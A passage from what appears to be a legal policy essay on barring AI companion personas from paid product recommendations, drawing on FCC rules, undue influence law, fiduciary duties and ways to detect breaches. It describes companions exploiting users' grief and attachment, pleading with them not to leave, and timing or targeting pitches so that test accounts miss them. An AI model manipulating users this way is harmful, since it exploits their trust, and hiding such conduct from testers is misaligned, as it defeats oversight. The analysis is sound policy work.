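Under the FCC's policy, a bear who may not sell cereal at 8:31, too close to his own show, may sell it at 8:40, once another show has begun. A companion app has no such break between shows, because Mia takes part in every conversation, may remember last month's, and can send a message at breakfast. The model rule therefore drops the adjacency condition, which makes it stricter than the American precedent and closer to Canada's rule.

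A company might ask for an equivalent of the 8:40 slot. A time gap like Britain's two hours would achieve little, since Mia can bring up the man's insomnia again the next day as if they had never stopped talking. Requiring a change of subject would be no better, because conversations change subject anyway and the company could steer one towards the product.

Using a different speaker to sell is more promising. The company could offer a shopping assistant with a different name and voice and no access to what the user has told Mia. The user would have to open the assistant on his own initiative, because if Mia invited him, her influence over him would carry over to the shopping.

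### Seven examples

A labelled banner beside the chat is lawful, even if the company used the conversation to choose it. The rule would apply only if the banner used Mia's name, face or voice. If the man asks Mia whether the mattress in the banner is any good, she can tell him its price and firmness. But if her maker earns money from the sale, she must not praise the mattress, and she should explain why.

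Suppose a widow tells her companion that she has hardly slept since the funeral. It comforts her, then suggests a camomile tea whose maker has paid for the mention. The rule forbids this even if the mention is labelled as an ad, though the persona could suggest camomile tea in general or name a brand that earns the company nothing. The tea costs a few dollars and may even help, so she loses little money. But the company has sold an advertiser access to her grief, when she is unlikely to wonder who profits. It would be more disturbing if the suggestion came from a griefbot imitating her dead husband. Figueroa describes how griefbots could nudge mourners to buy products that remind them of the deceased.

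The rule works worst when the user asks for a recommendation. A man asks Mia for good running shoes, and her maker earns a commission on most of the pairs she might name. Television has no precedent for this, because a child could not ask the bear a question. Read literally, the rule would let Mia recommend only shoes that earn her maker nothing, and those may be worse. The man also knows he is shopping, so confusion is less of a concern.

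The conflict of interest is real, however. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), describes a hypothetical AI travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. A sensible exception would let Mia open a labelled list of shoes, with neutral descriptions and a ranking that ignores commissions. Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment suggests that taking away the persuasion would remove much of the danger.

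The rule also covers a persona that sells its own premium tier. If Mia offers the man a photograph that only subscribers can see, she is promoting a paid product, because her maker earns the subscription fee. The app may display a plain notice of what the premium tier costs, and Mia may say what it includes if he asks. But his attachment to her makes even an impersonal notice more effective, and the rule doesn't prevent that.

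A persona that pleads with a user not to leave does not break the rule, however upsetting the plea, because it offers nothing for sale. Lawmakers could expand "paid product" to include the user's existing subscription, but the rule would then cover pleas on subscription apps and not the same pleas on free ones. A separate rule would be better, such as Washington's ban on simulated distress when a minor tries to leave. The simplest version would require a persona to accept it when a user says goodbye.

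A licensed cartoon bear in an AI toy is the closest example to what the FCC had in mind in 1974. If the bear tells a five-year-old that his wonderful new treehouse is in the shops, he breaks the rule. The toy's maker may earn nothing from the treehouse, but the studio that owns the bear does, which is why the definition of "paid" includes anyone with a financial stake in the persona. The rule would probably not stop him from telling a bedtime story set in the treehouse. The FCC left a similar gap for toy-based cartoons in 1991, but a toy that makes up stories every night could mention far more products than a weekly cartoon.

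A political donation is not a product, so the rule as written would let a persona urge a user to give $50 to a candidate. Lawmakers could extend it to any request for money that someone has paid the company to make. They would have good reason to, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did.

But a company may want a candidate to win even if no one pays it. Goutbeek points out that AI companies have large financial stakes in regulation, and that Elon Musk has already trained Grok to match his political views. A rule based on payment would miss unpaid appeals for a candidate, while one based on content would restrict political speech, which American courts protect much more strongly than advertising. This example is better left to election law.

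### Undue influence

The FCC's reasons concerned children, so a rule for adults needs further support. That support might come from the law of undue influence, which lets a court set aside a transaction if one person got another's consent through improper pressure or by abusing a relationship of trust.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave a leading statement of the English law of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). In each of the eight cases it decided, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his company. Lord Nicholls explained that someone who claims undue influence can normally shift the burden of proof by showing that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that the transaction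 was fair.

Lord Nicholls also wrote that a person who has received advice from a solicitor or another outsider may fully understand a transaction and "yet still be acting under the undue influence of another". If such advice may not be enough, a notice that the sleep app's maker pays for Mia's recommendation may not be enough either. His point is the best legal support for the premise that a label does not solve the problem.

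But the doctrine doesn't suit small sales well. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every birthday present or reasonable legal fee. A man who sleeps badly has an ordinary reason to buy a $12 sleep app, so the purchase needs no explanation. The husband who spent $10,000 on extras with a virtual girlfriend might have a better case, though he would have to sue to get his money back.

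He would also have to say who had influenced him. Paterson and Bant (2026) note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI companion is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have set. A court could attribute the influence to the company, which designed the persona and takes the money. But a user may trust Mia completely without ever having thought about the company.

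*Etridge* suggests how the law could reach a sponsor too. The banks had not themselves influenced the wives, and in most of the cases the question was whether the banks had been on notice of what the husbands had done. A sleep-app maker that pays for Mia's recommendation is paying for her influence, so it can hardly say it was unaware of it.

The definition of undue influence in California's law on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults fits companions better in some ways. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* requires a court to consider the victim's vulnerability, which can include isolation, emotional distress and dependency, and whether the influencing party knew or should have known about it. The court must also consider tactics such as the "use of affection". The widow's case has several of these features, and the company has a record of her distress because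 she typed it into the app. But the persuasion must also overcome her free will and lead to an unfair result, and selling her tea at a normal price would probably do neither.

### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty could apply even when the user loses little. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes such duties as obligations to refrain from self-dealing, which the law typically places on lawyers, guardians, company directors and other trusted parties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the idea to developers of AI assistants, who would be barred from putting their own or third parties' interests above the user's. If Mia's maker owed this duty, it could not have her recommend a sponsor's sleep app to the man when it knew of a better one for him.

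It is less clear that Mia's maker owes him such a duty. A doctor must put the patient first, but a friend who earns a free month at the gym for recruiting another member breaks no law. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, proposes deciding each case by how the company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. A company that sells a companion as a therapist would owe its users more than a company whose users treat an ordinary chatbot as an authority. Where the duty applied, it would bar kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and the company could not escape it through its terms of service. These bans could cover the sponsored sleep app and many of a persona's appeals to subscribe.

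Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty. It would bind companies whose AI acts with authority delegated by a user, starting in fields such as health care and finance. It would not cover Mia as long as she only talked, but it might apply if the man authorised her to choose and buy a sleep app for him.

They also doubt that American courts would impose the duty without a new law, because an agency relationship requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. Marks thinks courts can start imposing it now, since they have long recognised new relationships of trust based on the facts of a case. That is possible, but courts can act only when somebody sues, and few people will sue over $12.

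Loyalty does not necessarily require a ban. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would let a chatbot deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, removing it or declining to answer. For example, if payday lenders had funded a chatbot's maker, the chatbot would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to weigh it, and an alternative to switch to. An attached user may have no alternative, because no other company offers Mia.

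Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, objected to an earlier proposal to impose fiduciary duties on online platforms. They feared that it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and discourage stronger regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, summarises another of their objections, which is that without changes to corporate law, duties to shareholders would override duties to users.

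Their objections are a good reason to prefer a specific rule. If the law only requires a company to be loyal to its users, its managers must keep weighing users' interests against profits, and they have an obvious reason to favour profits. They would have much less to weigh under a ban on paid recommendations by personas.

### The charge of paternalism

The model rule would still let an adult use a sleep app, and restricts only how the company may profit from his trust. He could seriously object to a law that kept the app from him, on the grounds that he does not need the state to protect him from it.

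The law also protects adults in other relationships without treating them as children. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) notes that the law adds safeguards when people become vulnerable, for example when they change a will late in life. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, points out that mental-health professionals need expertise and a licence to work with people of any age. She also observes that people accept rules for minors more readily than rules for adults. A rule for adults may therefore be harder to pass, even if there are good reasons for it.

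The charge of paternalism is more convincing when an adult knows about the payments and accepts them. Someone who can't afford a subscription might agree to sponsored recommendations from Mia in return for free service. If he understands the arrangement, it is hard to see why the law should forbid it. Erickson takes a similar view of risky products, arguing that a loyal chatbot could warn a user about vaping and still give him information about it.

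Lawmakers could meet this objection by letting adults opt in. The company would have to ask on a plain settings screen, explain who pays for what, and let users change their minds at any time. Mia would not be allowed to ask, since a user might agree only to please her. An opt-in would weaken the rule, because many people would accept without reading, but it would also make the rule easier to defend in court.

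A state can protect some vulnerable adults without a general ban. Huntington reports that New York gives free AI companions to older people and made the programme permanent after a pilot with 900 devices. As the customer, the state could require in its contract with the supplier that the companions not sell anything. This would be far less difficult legally than passing a law that covers every company.

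### Detecting breaches in private chats

Television commercials are public, and stations keep logs of them. A chatbot writes each recommendation for one person in a private conversation, and usually only the company has records of all its users' chats. Goutbeek notes that regulators have no clear way to observe how these systems behave in personalised conversations that may last for months or years.

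A paid recommendation can also look exactly like an unpaid one, whereas anyone who saw the Hot Wheels commercial could tell it was a commercial.

Test accounts are the cheapest way to look for breaches. A law clinic at Sciences Po in France tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC. If a persona makes a sponsored recommendation in 1% of conversations, testers who run 300 conversations have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, they need about 3,000 conversations for the same chance.

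Testers may also miss a persona that sells only to certain people or only after a long time. AIhub notes that a request for quick weeknight recipes may suggest that the user is a working parent. A company could aim its pitches at users whose chats reveal such details, which a new test account would lack. A persona might also wait to sell until a user had confided in it for weeks. Goutbeek cites tests with a similar delay, in which ChatGPT gave accounts posing as 13-year-olds some harmful answers within two minutes but produced a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes.

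When testers find a recommendation, they still have to work out whether it was paid for. They could ask the same question thousands of times and see whether one brand comes up more often than its price, quality and popularity would explain. If it does, that would justify an investigation but would not prove payment.

Goutbeek proposes an independent body to test companions and publish the results, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars in Europe since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot punish manufacturers, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car. Public ratings could similarly embarrass a company whose personas pester users to subscribe. They would do less about secret payments, because testers cannot see a hidden commission in a conversation the way they can see damage in a crash test.

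Auditors with access to a company's systems could find much more. They could read the instructions for each persona, search past conversations for sponsors' names, and repeat a conversation with the sponsor's instructions removed. They would also need to examine how the company trained the model, since training can build in a preference for a brand without any written instruction. Some researchers have proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of a reply as the model generates it. If a company used such auctions, auditors would find no separate advertisement to inspect.

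The main drawback of audits is the loss of privacy. People tell companions things they tell nobody else, and many would be horrified if a stranger read what they said, even to protect them from advertisers. Auditors could reduce this problem by having software count product names and by reading conversations only with the user's permission.

Advertising contracts are easier to inspect than conversations and contain far less about users. A sponsor wants to know what it is paying for, so it and the AI company will normally keep records of the product, the price and how often the product appeared. A law could require AI companies to give a regulator all their advertising contracts. A company would be very unlikely to submit a contract for something the rule forbids, but its lawful contracts for banners and shopping lists would show which brands pay it. Auditors could then check whether Mia recommends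 those brands unusually often.

The law could also make sponsors report what they pay AI companies, and punish sponsors that buy a persona's recommendation. A regulator could then compare an AI company's reports with those of its sponsors, much as the FCC checked stations' renewal forms against their public files. Both companies would have to lie to hide a payment.

Lawsuits by users are unlikely to make up for weak detection. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users cannot see when an AI steers them towards a company's commercial partners, and that each user usually loses little. They propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including when an AI agent books a partner's expensive hotel. Such reports might reveal errors, but a company has little reason to report steering it intended.

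Contracts don't help when a company uses a persona to promote its own subscription, because there is no outside sponsor. Test accounts work much better here. If Mia tells a tester to upgrade so that she can send a photograph, the tester already knows that the company gets the money.
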